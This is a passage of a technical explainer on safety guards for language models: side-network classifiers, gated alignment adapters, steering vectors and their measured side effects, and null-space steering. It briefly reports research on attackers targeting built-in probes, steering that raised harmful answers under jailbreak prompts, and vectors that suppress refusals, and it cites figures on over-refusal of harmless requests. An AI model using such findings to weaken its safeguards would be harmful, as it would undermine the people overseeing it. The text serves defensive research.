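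Anthropic's researchers obtained similar results with models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to detect requests about biological weapons and measured performance only over false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. This is more informative for a filter than an ordinary AUC, which mostly reflects thresholds that no company could use. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier using 2% of the main model's compute. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer, branching off just before the end, did slightly better than a separate classifier using 25%. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. The researchers preferred a branch to training the main model as a classifier because such training could have side effects on the model's performance and make later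 fixes harder.

The one-way rule limits the side network to what the base model computes anyway. Krishna and colleagues gave their separate 7B filter a written question, such as whether a statement was toxic. They couldn't do this for the side networks, because the base model would have read the question too, which would have changed its activations.

A side network may also fail together with the base model. If a disguised request causes the base model to misrepresent what the user wants, the side network reads activations that contain the same error. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that their probes might do worse against attackers who target them directly, partly because the probes are built into the model under attack. None of their harmful test prompts came from people attacking the probes. About 4,000 were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and about 2,500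 came from testers who had been attacking other classifiers. Anthropic's later cascade did well against human attackers, but its decisions depended only partly on its probe.

### Read-only guards on larger models

Later papers also use read-only designs. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that uses a frozen model's activations to score each partial answer. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, extends the idea to base models with up to 122 billion parameters. Its side network gives every layer a weight that can differ from token to token, and it can score the text while the base model is still generating it. Of the unsafe answers it detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of their length. The side network doesn't change the base model's logits or the procedure for picking tokens.

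A component that only reads the base model's activations can still slow it down. In Apple's tests, the ladder network added less than 1% to the number of arithmetic operations but about 5% to the running time, in unoptimised code. Alibaba's engineers had the same problem, since poorly timed communication between processors can make the base model wait for the guard. The guard reduced the 122B model's output speed by 2.4% to 4.6% before they reorganised this work, and by 0.8% to 2.3% in the final measurements.

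False alarms are a bigger concern. On two collections of harmless requests that look harmful, the versions of *PGuard* flagged 6% to 16%, while five separate filters flagged 4% to 10%. On Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, the *PGuard* versions flagged only 0.2% to 0.6%. Having a separate reasoning model review the flagged answers can remove some false alarms. For one version, this review reduced the share of Alpaca answers blocked from 0.215% to 0.056%. The reviewer cannot catch harmful answers that the side network missed, because it never receives them.

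### Mixing two sets of logits

A classifier can only let a reply through or block it. The alignment adapter, the second component from Krishna and colleagues, influences what the reply says. It is a side network that computes its own logits for the next token, and the system mixes them with the base model's:

$$M(x, \lambda) = \operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda z_b(x) + (1 - \lambda) z_a(x)\big].$$

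Here $z_b$ and $z_a$ are the logits of the base model and the adapter, and softmax converts logits into probabilities. $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and has the same role as $\alpha$ in side-tuning.

Suppose only two tokens can follow a harmful request: "comply", which starts a helpful answer, and "refuse", which starts a refusal. The base model gives them logits of 2 and 0, while the adapter gives them −1 and 3. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mixed logits are 0.5 and 1.5, so the probability of a refusal is $e^{1.5}/(e^{0.5} + e^{1.5})$, or about 0.73.

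| $\lambda$ | Mixed logit for "comply" | Mixed logit for "refuse" | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 0.98 |

An operator can therefore make the system stricter by changing one number, without retraining. The same method works with an ordinary model and a safety-tuned copy, but it requires running two full models for every token. The adapter adds far less computation because it reuses the base model's activations.

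Used this way, the adapter also affects harmless requests, so a fixed mixture preserves the base model's behavior only approximately at best. Unless $\lambda$ is 1, the probabilities stay the same only if the adapter's logits equal the base model's or all differ from them by the same constant. Suppose that in a bread recipe the base model gives "flour" a logit of 2 and "butter" a logit of 0, and the adapter gives them 1.5 and 0. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the probability of "flour" falls from 0.88 to 0.85. The KL divergence for this token is only about 0.0035, but the same shift at every token of a 300-token recipe would add up to about 1.

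The one-way flow also holds only within a single step. After the system picks a token from the mixed probabilities, the base model reads that token before computing the next one. The adapter never writes to the activations directly, but it affects later ones through the tokens it helps choose.

### A small network that has to write

Krishna and colleagues tested alignment adapters on Zephyr-7B, an open model trained to be helpful but not specifically to be safe. They trained the adapters on pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, making the preferred reply more probable. They measured the result with two benchmarks. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a model's answers to forbidden requests are, so a lower score is safer. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade the quality of ordinary conversation.

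Writing good text was much harder for a tiny network than classifying it. The ladder network that had done best as a classifier wrote poor replies on its own. Its harmfulness score on StrongREJECT was low, but partly because its replies were too poor to include useful instructions for things like making a weapon.

The researchers then built an improved ladder network that learned a correction to the base model's logits instead of a complete reply. At its best setting, $\lambda = 0.4$, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by 45% and kept 91% of the base model's MT-Bench score. At stronger settings, conversation quality fell quickly.

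Their third adapter duplicates the last two layers of the base model and fine-tunes only the duplicates. It branches off in the same way as Anthropic's retrained last layer, but it produces text instead of a verdict. It shares all the computation up to the branch, and before training it behaves exactly like the base model. It reduced the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score, with about 6% more computation. Fine-tuning the whole model with LoRA gave similar results, reducing the StrongREJECT score by 93% and keeping 90% of the MT-Bench score.

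The adapters without a gate therefore did not greatly improve the trade-off between safety and quality. Safety training reduced general performance by 8% with the better adapter and by 10% with LoRA, a loss known as the alignment tax. The better adapter's main benefit was that developers could store it separately and adjust its strength.

### Switching the adapter off for safe requests

The alignment tax fell once Krishna and colleagues combined the two components. The classifier first judges the request, and its verdict sets $\lambda$:

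$$\lambda(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the classifier judges } x \text{ safe}, \\ \lambda_0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $\lambda$ is 1, the adapter's term disappears from the mixture, leaving exactly the base model's logits, however bad the adapter's output is. A developer can therefore retrain the adapter without changing any reply to a request that the classifier judges safe. Replacing the classifier affects only the requests on which the old and new versions disagree, as with an outside filter.

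The adapter doesn't alter the model's activations, so the classifier can read them in their original form during the same pass through the model. If the adapter changed them, the classifier would also read the adapter's effects, or the system would need a separate pass for the classifier.

| Zephyr-7B with | Reduction in StrongREJECT score | MT-Bench score kept | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
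| LoRA fine-tuning | 93% | 90% | none |
| Improved ladder network, no gate | 45% | 91% | 0.7% |
| Duplicated layers, no gate | 86% | 92% | 6.3% |
| Improved ladder network, gated | 93% | 98% | under 2% |
| Duplicated layers, gated | 83% | no discernible loss | under 8% |

The gated ladder network matches LoRA on safety and reduces the alignment tax from 10% to 2%. However, the 93% may partly reflect poor answers rather than well-judged refusals, as the first ladder network's gain did. In this test $\lambda_0$ was 0, so whenever the gate fired, the small adapter wrote the reply alone, and its writing is weakest in that setting.

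### Where the lost points come from

A gated system's losses are easier to explain than those of a fine-tuned model. With the gate off, the system is the base model, and because the researchers always took the most probable token, its replies matched the base model's word for word. MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so apart from random variation in the grading, the 2% loss must come from questions on which the gate fired by mistake. If the gate fires on a share $q$ of harmless questions and each false alarm lowers the score by $d$ on average, the overall loss is $q \times d$. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so two or three false alarms followed by bad replies would be enough to explain the loss.

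Both gated systems used the same classifier, so they should have had much the same false alarms, but they replied to the flagged requests differently. The duplicated layers produce replies almost as good as the base model's, which probably explains why false alarms had no visible effect on their MT-Bench score. Missed harmful requests also had an effect. Adding the gate to the duplicated layers raised the remaining StrongREJECT score from 14% to 17% of the base model's, as one would expect if the base model answered the requests the gate missed.

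The same reasoning applies to MMLU, the general-knowledge test. If a LoRA-tuned model loses points there, the cause could be anywhere in its altered weights. With a gated system, the developer can list the questions on which the gate fired, and that list will include every changed answer. The base model's knowledge is intact, and a better gate would recover the points. Krishna and colleagues also accepted correct MMLU answers in the wrong format, so an adapter that changed only the layout of an answer would lose few points.

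*HyperSafe*, by Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), adds a ladder network, a type of side network, to models that have become less safe after fine-tuning for particular tasks. The side network scores each request. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets a refusal, and if it is below, the fine-tuned model answers unmodified. A second network generates the side network's weights from the model's activations on 50 sample prompts, so developers don't have to train a new side network for every fine-tuned model. On three collections of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from an average of between 19% and 31% to below 1%.

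Average accuracy on twelve tasks fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for versions of Llama 3 8B. Accuracy hardly changed on ten of the tasks, and MMLU went from 61.1% to 61.0%. But on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by subject, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%. A refusal is never the right category, so the gate must have blocked at least 3.5% of these harmless stories. A safety classifier may misclassify stories about wars and murders as harmful requests, although the equivalent system for Qwen2 7B lost no accuracy on the same task. On Dolly, a collection of general instructions, the score fell by about 9%, from 37.8 to 34.4.

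Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.8% to 34.1%, although a system that can only replace answers with refusals should not be able to raise accuracy. The increase is probably noise between runs, so the losses of 0.1 to 0.4 points on other tasks may also be noise. The drops on AG News and Dolly are more than eight times as large as any of those losses.

Aliev and colleagues also found that the gate needs harmless examples as much as harmful ones. When they left out the part of the training that checked the gate's decisions on safe prompts, the side network blocked too many safe prompts and accuracy fell on every task in that experiment. Using 10 sample prompts instead of 50 had a similar effect, while the share of harmful answers stayed at or below 0.4%, so a developer who measured only safety would not have noticed the problem.

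### More gates and larger models

Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that a poor classifier could make their system less safe or introduce new biases. They combined at most two modules, one classifier and one alignment adapter. A company might want separate pairs for weapons, self-harm and fraud, so that different teams could maintain them. The system would still preserve the base model's behavior exactly when all the gates stayed off, but this would happen on fewer requests. With ten gates that each fire by mistake on 0.5% of harmless requests, independently of one another, about 4.9% of harmless requests would set off at least one. When two gates fired together, the developers would need a rule for mixing the logits, and each adapter would affect replies that another team had tested without it.

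The evidence also differs by model size. Alibaba's results show that a side network can read a 122B model's activations with little overhead, but its guard does not write any part of the reply. The alignment results come from a single 7B model, on which the lightest adapters could not match direct fine-tuning without a gate. A company with a larger model could use the side network only as a gate and answer flagged requests with a fixed refusal, as *HyperSafe* does, so that the side network would not have to write anything. But the company would lose the adjustable, partly helpful replies that logit mixing was meant to provide.

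## Steering vectors and the behaviours they change by accident

Unlike a side network, which only reads the base model's activations, a steering vector changes them. It is a list of numbers that the system adds to the activations while the model runs, to strengthen or weaken some behaviour, such as refusing requests or giving short answers. A vector takes little data and computing power to make, and a developer can adjust its effect by multiplying it by a single number.

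### Building a vector and adding it

Developers usually build a steering vector from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For a vector that shortens answers, one prompt in each pair might ask for a single sentence and the other for a full explanation. The developer runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. Anything the two prompts share, such as their topic, largely cancels out. Averaging over many pairs removes more of the accidental differences, leaving a direction associated with brevity.

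Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs for each vector. If $h_\ell(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ for the last token of prompt $x$, the vector is

$$v = \frac{\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|}, \qquad \bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big[h_\ell(x_p^+) - h_\ell(x_p^-)\big].$$

Here $x_p^+$ is the prompt that brings out the behaviour and $x_p^-$ is the one that suppresses it. Dividing by the length $\|\bar\delta\|$ keeps only the direction. To steer the model, the system replaces the activations at that layer with

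$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha\,\bar n_\ell\, v,$$

where $\bar n_\ell$ is the typical length of the activations at the layer and $\alpha$ is the strength coefficient. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (5, 3) and (1, 5). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). If the typical length is 50 and $\alpha$ = 0.02, the system adds (0.6, 0.8) to the activations for every token of the prompt and the answer. In simplified code:

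```
for i, layer in enumerate(base_layers):
    h = layer(h)
    if i == 16:
        h = h + strength * v
```

Steering changes no weights, so setting the strength to 0 restores the base model exactly. At any other strength, every layer after the one where the vector is added receives altered activations. Suppose a later layer uses the first number to set the length of the answer and the second to set how readily the model refuses. Adding (0.6, 0.8) changes both. A developer who wanted only shorter answers would need a vector whose second number is 0. Nothing in averaging 50 differences makes that number 0, although some newer methods try to. As with the alignment adapters, the altered words also affect the rest of the answer.

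A steering vector without a gate acts on every token of every request, so no request is guaranteed to get exactly the base model's behaviour. The developer has to measure how far the system's behaviour has changed.

### Steering 67 behaviours and measuring the rest

Developers usually check a vector's side effects afterwards, on a few measures they choose. Ong and colleagues instead listed 67 behaviours and measured how steering each one affected all the others. The list covers coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and includes behaviours such as using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They tested three open models: Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. They counted only vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors respectively.

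The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Take the entry for the effect of steering towards empathy on how often the model gives examples. The researchers used 96 prompts, ranging from vague requests to borderline-harmful ones. For each prompt they ran the model at five strengths, four times each, and a separate model rated the use of examples in all 20 answers on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings as the strength increased. The matrix entry is the average slope over the $P$ prompts:

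$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\hat\beta_{ijp}.$$

Multiplying the slope by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change in the rating. For example, if the rating climbs steadily from 2.0 at a strength of −0.02 to 2.4 at 0.02, the slope is 10, the width is 0.04 and the total change is 0.4 points. The researchers set the range for each vector so that the text stayed coherent. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model, each rated for all 67 behaviours.

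Steering had a statistically significant side effect in 33% of the tested pairs on the smaller Gemma model and in about half on the other two, or between 22 and 33 side effects for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The tests could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.1 points, so the true number of side effects may be higher.

Ong and colleagues also added a random direction to the activations, to check whether any added vector would disturb the model. Even at 7.5 times the normal strength, it changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The median side effect of the steering vectors was about 30 times as large, although the control covered only six entries of the matrix and used one random seed. The side effects therefore seem to come from the particular directions that developers use.

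Steering the smaller Gemma model to explain more clearly why it was declining or restricting a request, which someone might well want for safety, also raised "initiative", meaning unrequested suggestions and next steps. The increase of 1.09 points was the largest side effect on that model. Other safety vectors had much less effect on other behaviours. Steering towards the detection of harmful intent affected only 9 other behaviours on the same model, while steering towards initiative affected 36.

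Some of these side effects follow largely from how the behaviours are defined. Steering towards minimal answers lowered initiative by 0.90 points, for example, and a minimal answer is by definition one without unrequested additions. Ong and colleagues checked whether such pairs explain why side effects are so common. Pairs of behaviours that almost never appear together in ordinary answers made up between 12% and 17% of the significant effects, which is about their share of all pairs, so overlapping definitions don't explain it.

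The ratings are a weaker point. A second judge model from another family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 important behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the researchers' standard for only four.

### One pattern behind most of the changes

On each of the three models, a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. The figure would be 100% if all the vectors had the same profile of side effects, only stronger, weaker or reversed. The pattern runs from elaborate answers to terse ones. Vectors at the elaborate end make the model volunteer suggestions, give examples and explain background, and vectors at the terse end make it do less of all three.

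Answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, which limits how much of the shared pattern could come from judge models rating long answers higher on many things at once. In answers without steering, the leading pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation in ratings. Most of the shared pattern therefore comes from steering rather than the rating method.

Given this result, developers can start with a quick test of whether a new vector makes answers more or less elaborate. That test would not be enough for safety, because about half of the individual side effects remained largely intact when Ong and colleagues subtracted the main pattern. On the two Gemma models, more than half of the effect on four core safety behaviours lay outside that pattern.

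### Effects that differ by direction

On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer includes caveats, whereas an answer that opens with its own limits may stop soon afterwards. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. There were 39, 95 and 53 such pairs on the three models, and nearly all held up in further tests, apart from 7 of the 53 on Qwen.

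These pairs defeat a common shortcut. Developers often compare two steering vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \cos(b, a).$$

The measure gives the same number when the two vectors are swapped, so it predicts the same effect for the thoroughness vector on uncertainty as for the uncertainty vector on thoroughness. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, one of the predictions must have the wrong sign. The same problem affects any symmetric measure.

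Asymmetry is only part of the problem. A perfect symmetric measure would get one sign right in each opposite pair and both signs right in the remaining pairs, so it would be correct for 87% to 91% of these effects. Ordinary cosine similarity fell far short of this. It explained between 1% and 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours held out of the fit, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. The best refinement differed between models, so a developer could not choose it without first measuring the side effects.

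### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecasting method that treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model, instead of 128,000 steered ones.

They first train a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's rating from the activations four or five layers after the point where they add the vector. They then fit a matrix $W$ that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. To forecast what vector $v_i$ will do to behaviour $j$, they pass the vector through $W$ and apply the probe:

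$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

This can give effects with opposite signs in each direction. For example, suppose $W$ leaves vectors unchanged, thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.3), and uncertainty has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). The forecast effect of thoroughness on uncertainty is then 0.5, and that of uncertainty on thoroughness is −0.3. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0, so a forecast based on it would be zero in both directions.

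For the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases on the effects it flagged, and the differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance. The new method's clearer advantages are that it ranked side effects better overall and can make forecasts for behaviours that have no working steering vector.

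The forecasts were less useful for finding the largest side effects, because the tenth of cases they flagged included only about a fifth of them. Listing the behaviours that react most to steering in general predicted the size of side effects better, although that requires measurements from other vectors. The forecasts miss too much to replace testing, but a developer could use them to decide what to test first.

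### Unrelated vectors that change refusals

For safety, the most important side effect is a change in what the model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with vectors for traits such as openness, flattery and self-awareness, none of them explicitly about refusal. Without a jailbreak prompt, steering usually changed the rate of harmful answers to harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak prompts, which try to get round the model's safety training, steering raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50.

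The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more harmful requests, and on Qwen models it also sharply increased over-refusal. Li and colleagues trace such effects to each vector's overlap with a "refusal direction", the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Under one type of attack, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the safety effect on five of the six models, but only 2% on the smallest.

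Ong and colleagues found no such relationship on their three models, where vectors that overlapped more with the refusal vector did not produce more refusals. The two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers under attack and chose their refusal direction for how well it controlled refusals. Ong and colleagues used a judge's rating of how strictly the model handled requests, and built their refusal vector from contrasting prompts, as they did their other vectors. Both results may therefore be correct, but a developer can't treat low overlap as proof that a vector is safe. Even in Li and colleagues' work, removing the overlapping part of the vectors typically reduced their effect on safety by only 15% to 25%.

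### Steering compared with simply asking

A developer can also change a model's behaviour while leaving its weights frozen by putting an instruction before the user's message. A steering vector is therefore worth using only if it does something that an instruction does not.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* using SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Nineteen of the methods change activations, and the other four are two forms of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The task was to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary questions. One metric scores how clearly the concept appears, from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects, including those on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, harmful compliance and false refusals. The remaining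 three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

Yang and colleagues summarised the side effects by dividing the loss on each metric by the metric's range and averaging the eleven results, so a composite score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. In their strongest prompting method, another language model writes a short instruction for each concept. Every method that changes activations and expressed the concepts better than this prompting method also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR, one of the best activation methods, learns a direction at every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

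The result hardly depends on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws no other method beat prompting on both counts. When a few metrics received most of the weight, this still held in 89% of draws on the smaller model and 92% on the larger.

Prompting is not always the better choice, however. Methods such as A-PSR reach higher concept scores than the prompt does, and a developer who needs a very strong effect may accept the loss of relevance. Some of that loss also comes from the task itself, because a model that has to bring an unrelated concept into a bread recipe will stray from the recipe. Enforcing a safety rule might reduce relevance less.

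Yang and colleagues also tested whether the side effects stay the same when users write in another language. The table shows changes in the smaller model's scores, which are all on scales from 0 to 2. "Other" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other |
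|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The mean-difference vector, built much like the one at the start of this section, had the same intended effect in the other languages as in English, but its side effects more than doubled. A developer who tested it only in English would have missed this. Methods that learn their intervention through training generally had a better balance of intended effects and side effects than simple averages like this one, perhaps because training gives feedback on the text the model produces.

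Side effects generally grew with steering strength, although weak steering sometimes improved other scores. Some vectors slightly raised accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so they depended on the vectors' direction and were not a general effect of small disturbances.

### Safety properties that move together

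A vector meant to improve one safety property can make another worse. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured this on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered the models to reduce bias, to reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and, as a test of robustness, to suppress refusals. They then used 18 datasets to look for changes across nine areas of safety.

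Their measure of unintended change, which they call entanglement, is

$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d' - y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after steering, and the $n$ datasets exclude the area that the vector targets. Squaring the changes gives large ones more weight. If three scores change by 0, 0 and 12 points, $E$ is about 7 rather than the plain average of 4. It also counts improvements as well as losses, so it measures drift, not harm.

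Reasoning scores hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring particular brands, and in moral and political judgement. These changed by over 10% on Llama and about 5% on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour score fell by 76%. A developer who checked only for lost capability would therefore have found few problems.

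The changes also differed from model to model. Steering against hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama with right-leaning ones. Across the models, the shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. On Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could increase another. A team therefore can't assume that a steering method it tested on one base model will have the same side effects on another.

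Siu and colleagues divided the improvement on the target by the entanglement to find out which methods keep the drift small. A higher ratio is better, and a negative one means the target got worse. DIM removes the part of the activations that lies along a mean-difference vector, while ACE moves that part to a typical level instead of zero. CAA adds a mean-difference vector. PCA and LAT add the direction along which the activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

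| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

DIM had the most consistent results for bias, but LAT did best on two models. No method worked consistently well for hallucination, and four of the five made it worse on Gemma. The high ratios for bias need some caution because Siu and colleagues measure improvement as a share of the improvement still possible. A rise from 90% to 91% therefore counts as 0.10, while a one-point change in any other score counts as 0.01. The models already scored well on bias, and even successful vectors closed less than 20% of the remaining gap.

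ACE and DIM also had the best ratios for suppressing refusals, but Siu and colleagues did not test vectors that increase refusal, because earlier work had found that these make a model refuse everything. A safety team that wants more refusals of harmful requests therefore has to restrict where the vector acts.

### Limiting where a vector acts

One restriction is to reject vectors that change ordinary answers too much. In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded every combination of layer and strength that produced an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering against hallucination or refusal was more effective, but the entanglement often more than doubled. The filter approximately preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, but it compares only the predictions at the last token of each prompt, so it can miss differences that build up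 later in the answer.

Conditional steering, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a gate. The system compares the prompt's activations $h(x)$ with a stored condition vector $c$ and steers only if they are similar enough:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + g(x)\,\alpha\,\bar n_\ell\, v, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \cos(h(x), c) > \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When $g(x)$ is 0, the added term vanishes and the base model answers unaltered, as with the gated adapters from Krishna and colleagues.

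In Siu and colleagues' tests, the gate replaced the KL filter. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering without the filter, and its entanglement stayed close to the filtered version's. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective setting and added little drift. Conditional steering did badly on bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate the gate, and the gate fired too often.

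Even with a gate, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination left it more biased, worse at moral judgements and more likely to answer harmful requests. These changes must come mainly from test questions on which the gate fired. A better gate could prevent them, but it would not prevent side effects on requests that need steering. For example, a vector that prevents a false claim in a medical answer may still change the answer's tone or politics.

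Another early approach was to train the side effects away. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues trained the model to give similar outputs with and without the vector on harmless requests before steering it. This can make the vector disrupt ordinary use less, but the training changes the base model's weights, so removing the vector no longer restores the original model. A team that replaces the vector may also have to retrain the model.

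## Geometric constraints meant to confine a change

While a gate limits when a steering vector acts, some researchers try to limit what the vector can affect by controlling its direction or size. For example, if refusal and brevity had perpendicular directions inside the model, a developer might hope to strengthen one without changing the other.

### Perpendicular directions and independent behaviours

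Programmers borrowed the word "orthogonal" from geometry, where it means perpendicular. In a neural network, perpendicular directions offer a much weaker guarantee than orthogonal operations do in software.

In a layer with only two activations, $(x, y)$, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so a push along (1, 0) changes $x$ but not $y$. A probe that reads only $y$ will give the same score as before. However, the next layer may combine the two numbers. For example, one of its units might compute $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, which replaces any negative result with zero, as many neural networks do.

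| | Output at $x$ = 0 | Output at $x$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $y$ = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $y$ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

With $y$ at 0.5, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 0.5. With $y$ at 0, the same increase has no effect. If this unit helps to trigger refusals, a developer who tests the increase only on prompts where $y$ is 0 will find no side effect, but users whose prompts have a higher $y$ will get extra refusals.

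Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that in real models, too, two refusal directions can be perpendicular and still influence each other's effects. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.016, so almost any two unrelated vectors will pass a test for being nearly perpendicular. This fits with the cross-effect matrix from Ong and colleagues, in which cosine similarity explained little of the variation in side effects.

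### A push that vanishes for harmless prompts

A different constraint avoids the problem. If the push itself is zero for a harmless prompt, the later layers receive exactly the activations they would have received anyway, and it doesn't matter how they combine them. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built a steering method on this idea. They replaced the fixed steering vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a separate push from each prompt's activations $h$:

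$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. Ideally, $\Delta h$ would be zero for every harmless prompt and equal to a refusal vector $r$ for every harmful one. The refusal vector is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers.

To get the zeros, Sheng and colleagues collected the activations of about 14,000 harmless prompts, at the last token of each, and made them the columns of a matrix $H_b$. The requirement is then

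$$\Delta H_b = 0.$$

The sampled harmless activations must all lie in the null space of $\Delta$, which is the set of vectors that $\Delta$ maps to zero. This means that every row of $\Delta$ must be perpendicular to every one of those activations. Sheng and colleagues call the set of vectors perpendicular to all of them the null space of $H_b$, and they confine the rows of $\Delta$ to it.

Finding these vectors directly from 14,000 columns is slow. The smaller square matrix $H_b H_b^\top$ gives the same vectors, because if $x^\top H_b H_b^\top = 0$, then multiplying on the right by $x$ gives $\|H_b^\top x\|^2 = 0$, so $x^\top H_b = 0$. Sheng and colleagues took this shortcut from *AlphaEdit*, a 2025 method by Fang and colleagues for editing the knowledge stored in a language model. *AlphaEdit* applies the constraint to a change in the model's weights, so that correcting one fact should leave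 other stored knowledge unchanged.

A standard decomposition of $H_b H_b^\top$ produces a set of perpendicular directions and a number for each, its eigenvalue, that measures how much the harmless activations extend along it. Let $\hat U$ contain the directions whose eigenvalue is zero. The matrix

$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

keeps the part of an activation that lies along those directions and deletes the rest, so $P H_b = 0$. If the developer now writes $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, the push on the sampled harmless prompts is zero *whatever* numbers $\tilde\Delta$ contains.

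The remaining step is to choose $\tilde\Delta$ so that harmful prompts get the refusal vector. With the activations of 2,000 harmful prompts in $H_m$, and a copy of $r$ for each of them in $R$, Sheng and colleagues minimise

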